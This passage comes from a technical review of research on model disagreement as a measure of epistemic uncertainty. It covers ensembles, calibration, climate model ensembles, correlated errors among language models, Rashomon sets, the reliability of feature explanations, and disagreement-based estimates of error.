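To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the artificial source and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They call the resulting predictions a reference distribution. With 100 examples per dataset, its average variance was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's. They conclude that deep ensembles capture the variation due to seeds but miss the variation due to data.

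However, the missing data variation cannot explain the whole gap. In the reference distribution, seed variation was larger than data variation at almost every input, so seed variation alone probably averaged more than 0.02, about three times the ensemble's figure. Training length may account for some of the rest, since the reference networks all trained for 500 passes through the data, while the ensembles trained for 50, 250 or 500.

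A test on New York taxi trips supports the conclusion better. The researchers split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each, using different random seeds, to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The variance of the predictions averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds and 0.0033 from the data. An ordinary ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a variance of 0.0083, close to the amount due to seeds. Because each subset had only five seeds, the true contribution of the data may be smaller than 0.0033.

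Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. For an ordinary ensemble, this follows from the decomposition, because seed variation is on average only part of the variance, and the variance is only part of the epistemic error. But the bound applies to the error of a single member. Averaging many members removes most of the seed variation, so the error of the averaged prediction can be smaller than the disagreement.

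Some other methods gave estimates above the reference value, so those estimates were not lower bounds. With 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an average variance of 2.13, about 50 times the reference value. The Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one network's weights, gave 4.21, about 100 times the reference value. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to the methods' failure to learn the function from so little data.

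They also recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. In the straight-line example, 100 new outcomes near x = 0.5 would average about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.02. This average is four standard errors below the prediction, so the error would be easy to detect. An error that changes sign from one wave to the next is harder to detect, because it averages out over any region wider than a wave.

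### Whether calibration makes disagreement trustworthy

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a more optimistic criterion called epistemic calibration. An ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same set of predictions from its members, the share of "yes" outcomes equals the average prediction, and this holds for every such set. For example, if three models assign a group of applicants default risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, then 20% of that group should default.

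Let r be the share of "yes" outcomes in a group, p̄ the average prediction and V the variance of the members' predictions. The average squared distance between the predictions and r is

(r − p̄)² + V.

The members' expected squared error, measured from r, equals their disagreement V exactly when r = p̄, as it does in a calibrated ensemble. Hoarau concludes that calibrated models can be trusted "locally", and presents this as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues.

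The two results are compatible because r is an average over a group, not the true probability for each input. Measured from f*(x), the average squared error in the group is

Var[f*(x)] + (r − p̄)² + V,

where the first term is the variance of the true probabilities within the group. Calibration removes only the middle term. If every member predicted the overall default rate for every applicant, the ensemble would be perfectly calibrated and the members would never disagree, although the applicants' true risks could differ widely.

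A more serious problem is that calibration places no limit on V. Suppose half the applicants in a group default. One ensemble predicts 0.4 and 0.6 for all of them, and another predicts 0.1 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, so both pass the test, although the second has 16 times the variance. Epistemic calibration checks the average prediction, but not whether the amount of disagreement is right. Higher-order calibration also tests the spread.

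Few inputs receive exactly the same set of predictions, so Hoarau groups inputs with similar predictions. In tests on CIFAR-10, random forests, which average many decision trees, had the largest calibration error among the methods suited to the test. Grouping may have contributed to this. The score averages each tree's predictions over a group before measuring their error, but it calculates V separately for each input. The averaging partly cancels differences between trees, but those differences remain in V, so the score can penalize an ensemble whose members disagree a lot.

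### Climate models from different research centers

Networks that differ only in their seeds are likely to share errors. Models built by different teams might vary more. Climate scientists have debated this for decades, because they routinely compare simulations from many research centers. They call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity", which contains whatever models the centers contributed rather than a set designed to represent the range of plausible models.

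In *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman found that most climate models were closely tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with models from other centers. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 models were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

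Many climate models also share an error, producing too much rain in a band south of the equator in the Pacific. Baijun Tian and Xinyu Dong (2020) found that this error had persisted through three generations of models.

If the models' errors were independent and centered on zero, the error of an average of n models would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. *Challenges in Combining Projections from Multiple Climate Models* (Knutti et al., 2010) reports that the error falls more slowly than that.

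Shared errors don't necessarily make the spread among models misleading. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves (2010), in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, propose treating the real climate as one more member of the collection of climate models. If the models' standard deviation is s, the average of n models then has an expected squared error of s²(1 + 1/n), which never falls below s². On this view, s is a good measure of uncertainty, and the standard error, s/√n, is much too small. They ranked observations among the models' results and found that the collection represented the recent climate fairly well.

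This is weaker evidence about the future, because modelers adjust their models to match the climate they can observe. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examines when agreement would show that a prediction is probably true. One sufficient condition is that the collection very probably contains at least one model that is right about that prediction. This condition is a weaker form of the assumption behind version spaces, that the true function is among the candidates. Parker finds no good argument that today's collections meet such conditions for interesting predictions about future climate.

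### Language models from different companies

Researchers can check language models' answers immediately, so there is more direct evidence about their shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

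Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures, since two models that are both right will appear to share an error. This may explain part of the pattern for accurate models, because the fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the share of its recorded errors that come from the key.

Tempting wrong options can still make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

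Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

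All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and their answer matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 290 of them (90.9%). Kohli calculates that independent models would have reached 99.99%. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same answer, so their disagreement gave some warning. A third of the pairs came from those that people disagreed on most, so some of these errors are debatable.

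### Failures of the whole group

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on an eighth of the questions. But with the same figures, all three could also be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

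Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, no model answered ten of them correctly. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one is very likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share.

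Models that are all wrong may still disagree. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often four models from different companies gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Mistaken calculations can lead to many different numbers, so agreement on an answer is good evidence that it is right. The rate of shared wrong answers was 3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Liu attributes the shared errors on GPQA to misconceptions that the models have in common.

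The MMLU-Pro figure may be too high. The four models' most common answer was right on 46% of those questions, but Chen found that one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 85% of a sample from the same test. A problem with Liu's setup could have caused some of the shared errors.

A high correlation between models' forecasting errors doesn't by itself show that the models share mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for all three models, which makes their errors correlate even if their forecasts are independent. If every event had a true probability of 50% and the forecasts varied independently around it with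 a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. A better sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Agreement among repeated answers from a single model can be even less informative than agreement between models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

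### How much unanimity is worth

Unanimity is still evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right on 72% of all pairs and on 91% of those where the models were unanimous. But adding models does not always make unanimity more convincing. For example, all the models might share the same mistake on 3% of yes-or-no questions, while each errs independently on 20% of the rest.

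| Number of models | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 53% | 7% |
| 9 | 16% | 19% |
| 20 | 4% | 73% |

Adding the first few models exposes independent errors. But in a large group, at least one model usually errs even when the others are right, so most unanimous answers come from the shared mistake. A majority vote of the 20 models would still be right on about 97% of questions. Real models also all answer easy questions correctly, so their unanimous answers are more reliable than in this example.

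The models in a Rashomon set usually have more in common than language models from different companies, because they share training labels, recorded variables and a model class. COMPAS, for example, records rearrests, not new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest people in one neighborhood for the same behavior, every accurate model of rearrest will overstate how much crime they commit compared with people elsewhere. The models can agree perfectly and all make this error, and held-out data from the same source will not reveal it.

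## Whether the models are rival explanations or only rival predictors

Good models can agree about every applicant and still disagree about why people default. Suppose a lender records how many payments each applicant missed last year and how many reminder letters the applicant received. A computer sends one letter for each missed payment, so the two numbers are identical for everyone in the training data. People with no missed payments default 5% of the time, and the rate rises by 10 percentage points with each missed payment. Three models fit these data equally well:

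| Model | Points added to the 5% base risk | Risk with 3 missed payments and 3 letters | Risk with 3 missed payments and no letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments model | 10 per missed payment | 35% | 35% |
| Letters model | 10 per letter | 35% | 5% |
| Mixed model | 5 per missed payment, 5 per letter | 35% | 20% |

The models make the same prediction for everyone in the data, so every measure of disagreement is zero there. If the lender stops sending the letters, their predictions for someone with three missed payments will range from 5% to 35%.

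Even if the lender knew the true function f*, and so the default rate for every kind of applicant who exists, it could not tell whether the letters matter, and therefore which model is right, because no applicant has three missed payments and no letters.

A predictor only has to be accurate for cases from the same source as the training data, but an explanation also has to be right about what would happen if one feature changed and the other did not. Stopping the letters would prevent defaults if the letters model is the correct explanation, but would make no difference if the payments model is. The three models have the same loss, so fit gives no reason to prefer one, but the lender could test whether the letters cause defaults by withholding them from randomly chosen borrowers. In Young's terms, the uncertainty about the letters is mechanism-reducible.

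### Certain predictions and uncertain coefficients

Real features are seldom identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, show that in ridge regression, the range of a feature's coefficient over the Rashomon set widens as its correlation with another feature grows. The formula for the ellipsoid of good models shows by how much. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, a negligible penalty, and a tolerance ε on the average squared error. Around the best model's values,

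- each coefficient ranges over ±√(ε/(1 − ρ²)),
- the prediction for an input of (1, 1) ranges over ±√(2ε/(1 + ρ)),
- the prediction for an input of (1, −1) ranges over ±√(2ε/(1 − ρ)).

With ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Correlation | Coefficient | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 | ±0.14 |
| 0.9 | ±0.23 | ±0.10 | ±0.45 |
| 0.99 | ±0.71 | ±0.10 | ±1.41 |

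As the correlation rises, the models agree slightly more about applicants with similar values on both features and much less about the coefficients. Their predictions then differ mainly on inputs such as (1, −1), which almost never occur. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a difference of 2 is about 14 standard deviations from the mean.

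Retraining may not reveal the uncertainty about the coefficients. When two features are identical, ridge regression always splits the weight equally between them, because an equal split minimizes the penalty. Every retrained model would split the weight this way, and their agreement would come from the penalty.

### Explanations for individual applicants

Brunet and colleagues also tested whether disagreement in predictions indicates disagreement in explanations. They used Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the feature's real value replaces a reference value, such as its mean. The average is taken over the possible sets of other features that also take their real values. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Suppose applicants miss one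 payment on average. For someone who missed three, Shapley values attribute 20 points of risk to the missed payments in the payments model, 20 to the letters in the letters model, and 10 to each in the mixed model.

Brunet and colleagues used three public datasets, on credit card customers, borrowers and insured drivers. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, using 408 combinations of model type and settings with three seeds each, and kept the best 36. They also trained the best combination 100 times, changing only the seed. They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people outside the training data and compared the five largest between every pair of models. The table shows the average chance that two models' top fives contain different features or give a shared feature different signs. It also shows the chance of a contradiction, where a feature in either top five raises the predicted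 risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

| Dataset | Models compared | Different top five | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers | 36 best | 90.3% | 54.9% |
| Credit card customers | 100 seeds | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| Borrowers | 36 best | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Borrowers | 100 seeds | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Insured drivers | 36 best | 89.2% | 23.6% |
| Insured drivers | 100 seeds | 60.9% | 0.6% |

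The figures for different lists overstate the problem, because swapping the fifth and sixth most important features counts as much as replacing all five. Contradictions are more serious. They were far less common when only the seed changed than among the 36 best models, which also differed in type, settings and training sample. An ensemble that varies only the seed would therefore miss most of them.

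Brunet and colleagues then compared each person's mutual information with how well the models agreed on that person's top five features. If uncertain predictions were a good sign of uncertain explanations, the rank correlation would be strongly negative. For the credit card and driver data, it was between −0.17 and 0.23 across their setups, so mutual information was nearly useless for identifying uncertain explanations. For the borrowers, it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so mutual information was a moderate guide.

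Mutual information depends only on the models' predictions for the person being assessed, while an explanation also depends on how those predictions would change if the person's features were different. If two models make the same prediction for a person but have different Shapley values, they must predict differently for some other input, which may not resemble any real person. For example, explaining the risk of someone with three missed payments and three letters also requires a prediction for three missed payments and one letter.

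Later work also found disagreement about explanations. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a car would do in real driving scenes. They kept 100 tree-based models and 32 graph neural networks and ranked the features by importance for each model. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement averaged 0.32 for the tree-based models and 0.07 for the networks.

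Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the ranking includes features that hardly affect the prediction. Spieker and colleagues report much better agreement on which few features matter most, but their measure also counts agreement that the other features don't matter. With 42 features, two models with different top features would still score 0.90 out of 1.

Disagreement about explanations can shrink with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared the Shapley values of different types of well-performing model on five datasets, using training samples of increasing size. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 examples and gradually converged as the sample grew. The data must separate the features, however, so a million more applicants with one letter per missed payment would not help the lender.

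### The range of a feature's importance

An analyst can report how much each good model relies on a feature instead of choosing one model's answer. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the model reliance of a model f on a feature as

MR(f) = expected loss with the feature scrambled / expected loss with the real values.

A model reliance, MR(f), of 1 means that the model f does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) in the Rashomon set.

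Suppose that scrambling the missed payments doubles the squared error of the payments model. The extra error grows with the square of the coefficient, so reliance on missed payments is 2 for the payments model, 1.25 for the mixed model and 1 for the letters model. If the class allows negative coefficients, reliance has no upper limit. For example, a model that adds 20 points per missed payment and subtracts 10 per letter fits just as well and has a reliance of 5. The wide range correctly reflects that we can't tell from the data whether missed payments matter once the letters are known.

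Other measures of importance would not show this. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which measures how much a model relies on information in one feature that the others don't contain. One way to compute it is to scramble missed payments only among people with the same number of letters. This changes nothing, so all the models have a conditional reliance of 1 on both features. Dropping one feature and retraining gives the same result, because the other feature takes its place. Both methods correctly show that neither feature adds information to the other, but a lender who read the results as explanations would conclude that neither matters.

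Drawing conclusions about the world from the range requires a further assumption. Fisher and colleagues hope that at least one good model relies on the feature as much as the real process does, even if the process itself lies outside the model class. If so, the range includes the true reliance. They applied this to the COMPAS score, whose formula is secret, by fitting flexible models to predict it. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the main factors in the score. The assumption is easier to accept for a score, which a formula computes from a person's records, than for crime or default.

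### When the set changes with the sample

Model class reliance can vary a lot from one sample to another. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 samples with replacement from the same 124 artificial cases and found every good decision tree for each sample. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means that the feature doesn't matter, so some good trees did without it. In another sample, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make it essential.

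Their method combines the samples:

1. Draw a new sample with replacement from the data.
2. Find every model within the tolerance of the best one for that sample.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models.
4. For each value k, find the share of the models in which the importance is at most k.
5. Repeat this for many samples and average the shares.

The averages form a cumulative distribution of the feature's importance. In simulations where Donnelly and colleagues knew the true function, the method separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. On new datasets, intervals calculated from a single training set contained a feature's importance to the true function about 95% of the time. Each rival method tested almost always missed it for at least one feature.

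They then looked for genes linked to high levels of HIV in infected cells, using 14,614 cells and 100 candidate variables. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first. On average, 78.4% of the good trees gave it an importance above zero. Model class reliance would not have singled it out, because the gene's range of importance included zero in 96.2% of the samples.

The 78.4% is not the probability that the gene affects HIV. In the lender's data, the columns for missed payments and letters remain identical in every new sample. If the model class contains only trees with a single split, each feature appears in half of the best trees. If the lender adds a third identical column for reminder emails, the share for missed payments falls to a third, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. This again results from counting models equally, and it could also affect the HIV result if several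 genes tend to be active together.

Donnelly and colleagues prove that their importance distribution approaches that of the true function if models that are close to the truth in loss are also close to it in importance. They argue that this assumption is realistic for several classes, including linear models. It fails when features are identical, as in the payments and letters models, which have the same loss but opposite importances. An analyst needs the assumption to treat a good predictor as an explanation, but cannot confirm it by checking fit.

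### Models that part when conditions change

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently when deployed.

One example is an epidemic. In the simplest model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and recovers at a rate of γ per day. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits β = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, which means people stay infectious for 20 days on average. It also fits β = 0.30 and γ = 0.20, which means five days. If nobody takes precautions, 94% of the population eventually catches the disease in the first case and 58% in the second.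 Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from early case counts, but doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious. Both models are plausible explanations because their parameters describe things that researchers can check separately.

The weights of a neural network rarely have such a meaning, so researchers have to compare how the networks behave under new conditions. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was practically the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of damaged photographs, such as pixelated ones. A network that did well on one kind of damage did not necessarily do well on another. Networks that detect eye disease also differed more on images from a new type of camera than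 their ordinary test results suggested.

The closest case to the missed payments and letters comes from genetics. People often inherit neighboring DNA variants together, so a score that predicts a medical trait can use either of two neighboring variants and do about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that swapped such variants. The choice of variants affected how well a score worked in other populations, where people may not inherit the same variants together.

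These experiments show that disagreement on ordinary test data can greatly understate how much the models differ. They don't show that any of the models relies on the right features, since all 50 image classifiers could depend on the background of the photographs.

### Different weights, the same function

The opposite mistake is to count one function as many explanations. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Five different hidden units can be arranged in 120 ways that all compute the same function.

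A network with spare units can produce the same predictions with even more combinations of weights. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies a positive input by 2, and the output layer multiplies the result by 2 again, which contributes 4x to the prediction. Two units can produce the same total. One uses weights of 1.2 and 1.2 and contributes 1.44x, and the other uses 1.6 and 1.6 and contributes 2.56x. The squared weights sum to 8 in both versions, so a penalty on that sum doesn't favor either one. The two units can split the 4x in infinitely many ways without changing the total or the penalty.

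In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, David Rügamer proves that if the posterior concentrates on one function as data accumulate, the variance of its predictions vanishes, although the weights can remain uncertain. In an experiment on a network with five hidden units, the variance of the weights stayed about constant as the number of examples rose from 64 to 16,384, while the average prediction converged to the true function. Young's collapse theorem describes the reverse case, in which the networks agree although nobody knows the answer. Measures based on predictions correctly ignore the variation in the weights, because it is not uncertainty about borrowers or anything else outside the network.

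The leftover variation still matters to someone who works with the weights. Some methods for helping a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one protect the weights they estimate to be most important. Rügamer found that the leftover variation distorted these estimates, and that correcting for it helped the network adapt.

The distinction also matters when a network serves as a model of a brain. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that both artificial and biological networks can differ in structure yet turn the same inputs into the same outputs. A neuroscientist wants to know which structure the brain has, so networks with different structures are rival explanations, even though no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

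Networks with the same behavior can differ only in limited ways. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), mathematicians have known since the 1990s that, under certain conditions, a network's function determines its weights apart from simple symmetries. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard technical assumptions, the final layers of two networks with equivalent behavior differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, so those layers contain the same information in different coordinates.

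### Equal fit and equal credibility

Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination when the available evidence fits several theories and doesn't settle which is true. Some conclude that there is no reason to believe one of these theories over another. In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin reply that theories with the same observable consequences can still differ in how well the evidence supports them, because some support can come through other theories. They add that two theories may be indistinguishable only until scientists develop new instruments or learn more about related subjects.

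The same is true of models in a Rashomon set. If trials at other banks found that reminder letters have no effect on defaults, that would be strong evidence against the letters model, even though the model would still fit the lender's own data perfectly. A Bayesian would include this evidence in the prior, but an analyst who treats every model within the tolerance as an equally credible explanation leaves it out.

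A harder problem is that the true explanation may be missing from the set. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen warns that the best available explanation may only be the best of "a bad lot". Kyle Stanford gives historical grounds for this worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories as well as the ones they held.

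In the lender's case, people may miss payments and default because they have lost their jobs. If the lender didn't record employment, none of the three models can represent this cause. Increasing the tolerance would not help, because it only adds models that use the same features and fit worse. The lender is better off than Stanford's scientists in one respect, because anyone can read the list of recorded features and ask what is missing.

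Fisher and colleagues defend studying the whole set of good models by arguing that a range depends less on one analyst's choices than a single model does. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It ranks features using the single best tree, the best 100 trees, and at least 10,000 good trees, then compares the first two rankings with the third. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, the single tree scored −0.22 on a dataset called bank and 0.02 on one called anneal, while the best 100 trees scored 0.64 and 0.59. The single tree did much better on other datasets, scoring 0.71 on one about diabetes, for example. The comparison shows only that larger collections give more consistent answers, because the ranking from 10,000 trees is not itself the truth.

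The range is most convincing when it refutes a claim. If one good model ignores the letters, the data do not show that letters matter, and this conclusion holds even if every model in the set is a bad explanation. It is much riskier to infer that a variable matters because every good model relies on it. If the lender had never recorded the letters, every good model would rely on missed payments, and they would look essential even if job loss caused both the missed payments and the defaults.

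## Whether measured disagreement behaves like epistemic uncertainty

Researchers can test whether disagreement behaves like epistemic uncertainty without first settling what the good models represent. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should predict errors. It should fall as data accumulate, but not merely because the model gets bigger. It should rise on inputs unlike the training data, but not just because outcomes are noisy. It should also help researchers who can label only a limited number of additional examples choose which ones to label.

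### Predicting the error rate

Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of test images can disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they make identical errors, to 20%, if they never err on the same image. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that real networks disagree about as often as they are wrong. Counting disagreements on unlabeled images therefore gives an estimate of the error rate. The table shows averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

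| What differed between runs | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Runs trained on the same data disagreed slightly less often than they were wrong, as one would expect if varying the seed captures only part of the uncertainty.

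Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Take a yes-or-no problem and a group of cases for which a share q of all runs predict "yes". Two random runs give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). Now suppose that labels occur as often as the models vote for them, so that a share q of the group really is "yes". A random run is wrong on those cases with probability 1 − q and on the others with probability q. Its expected error is

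q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which equals the disagreement. With votes of 0.8 and 0.2, both are 0.32.

However, disagreement depends only on the models' votes. If they always split 80/20 between two answers, disagreement is 0.32 whichever answer is right, but the error is 0.2 if the majority is always right and 0.8 if the minority is. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between average error and average disagreement can't exceed a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. The equality between error and disagreement also holds only on average, since the models disagree more than they err on many cases and less than they err on many others.

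Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with those labels can compute the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that one can assume calibration on data from the same source as the training data.

Kirsch and Gal also point out that this kind of disagreement measures total uncertainty. If p̄ₖ is the share of votes for class k, two runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ p̄ₖ², which depends only on the average vote. A single network can satisfy the same equality. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 80% for every case in a group, and the analyst draws labels at random with that probability. Two draws differ 32% of the time, and if 80% of the cases are "yes", a draw is also wrong 32% of the time. With only one model,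 none of this disagreement comes from not knowing which model is right. Splitting the entropy doesn't solve the problem for models that output only labels. Each such model has an entropy of zero, so the split counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, even for a coin toss.

To test whether calibration can be taken for granted, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. But the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement was a good guide to which groups of images were harder, even where the proof that it equals the error rate no longer applied.

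Results on other kinds of shift are mixed. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet roughly satisfied the equality for all but three combinations of training and test style, one of which was training on photographs and testing on sketches. Kirsch and Gal cite work by Saurabh Garg and colleagues (2022), who estimated error under shift more accurately from the entropy of predictions than from disagreement. The entropy-based estimates also got worse as the shift grew.

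Elan Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) replaced the second run with a model trained to disagree. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes the method. An error is a disagreement with the true labels, so

error on new data = error on old data + increase in disagreement with the truth.

Measuring how much a deployed model's error rises from old data to new data requires new labels. Without them, the analyst can estimate a bound by training a "critic" that agrees with the model on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic's disagreement with the model rises by at least as much as the model's error does, the rise in disagreement is an upper bound on the rise in error. For example, suppose the model errs on 10% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 35% of new ones. Under that condition, the model's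 error on new data is at most 10% + (35% − 2%) = 43%, plus an allowance for sampling.

The condition on the critic is similar to, but weaker than, the requirement that the model class contain the truth. The critic must disagree with the deployed model at least as much as the truth does, but it need not be right about any particular case. *ODD* (2025), a later paper on such bounds, relies on a similar assumption. A badly trained critic would make the bound too low, just as a weak search of a Rashomon set understates disagreement.

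### More data and bigger models

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed two requirements: epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and rise as the model gets more flexible. Linear regression with uncorrelated variables illustrates both. If there are k coefficients with prior variance s², n examples and noise of variance σ², the average epistemic variance of a prediction is about

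k / (1/s² + n/σ²).

With s² = σ² = 1, 10 coefficients and 99 examples, this is 0.10. Doubling the number of coefficients doubles it, and increasing the number of examples to 199 halves it.

Fellaji and colleagues prove that the first requirement holds on average when the posterior is exact. A new label reduces the mutual information for a case by the amount of information that the label and the case's outcome share, which can't be negative. The proof assumes that the label and the outcome are independent once the true model is known. In Young's two-region example, labels from region A share no information with outcomes in region B, so they don't reduce the mutual information for cases in region B.

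The requirement about model size is less secure. Its proof compares a large model with an average over smaller ones, so a particular small model can be an exception. A larger network may also favor simple functions more strongly, which could justify greater certainty. But it would be suspicious if disagreement almost always fell as networks grew, because a larger network contains no extra information about the world.

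Fellaji and colleagues found this when they trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. The training sets ranged from 0.5% of the available data to all of it, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. The table shows how often average mutual information on the test set fell when they moved to the next larger training set or the next smaller network. Ideally, every figure would be 100%.

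| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble, more data | Ordinary ensemble, smaller network | Conflictual ensemble, more data | Conflictual ensemble, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88% | 17% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 42% | 15% | 98% | 100% |

Dropout did no better than ordinary ensembles on network size, with figures between 0% and 12%. Some methods also showed too little disagreement when data were scarcest. Fellaji and colleagues blame poor approximation of the posterior, since an exact posterior would meet the first requirement on average. But they don't know why disagreement falls as networks grow.

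Their remedy, the conflictual ensemble, biases each network toward a different class. For every 20 real examples, the training loss includes the equivalent of one fake example of that class. The fake examples have the most effect when there are few real ones to outweigh them, much like the different starting biases that Löhr and colleagues used.

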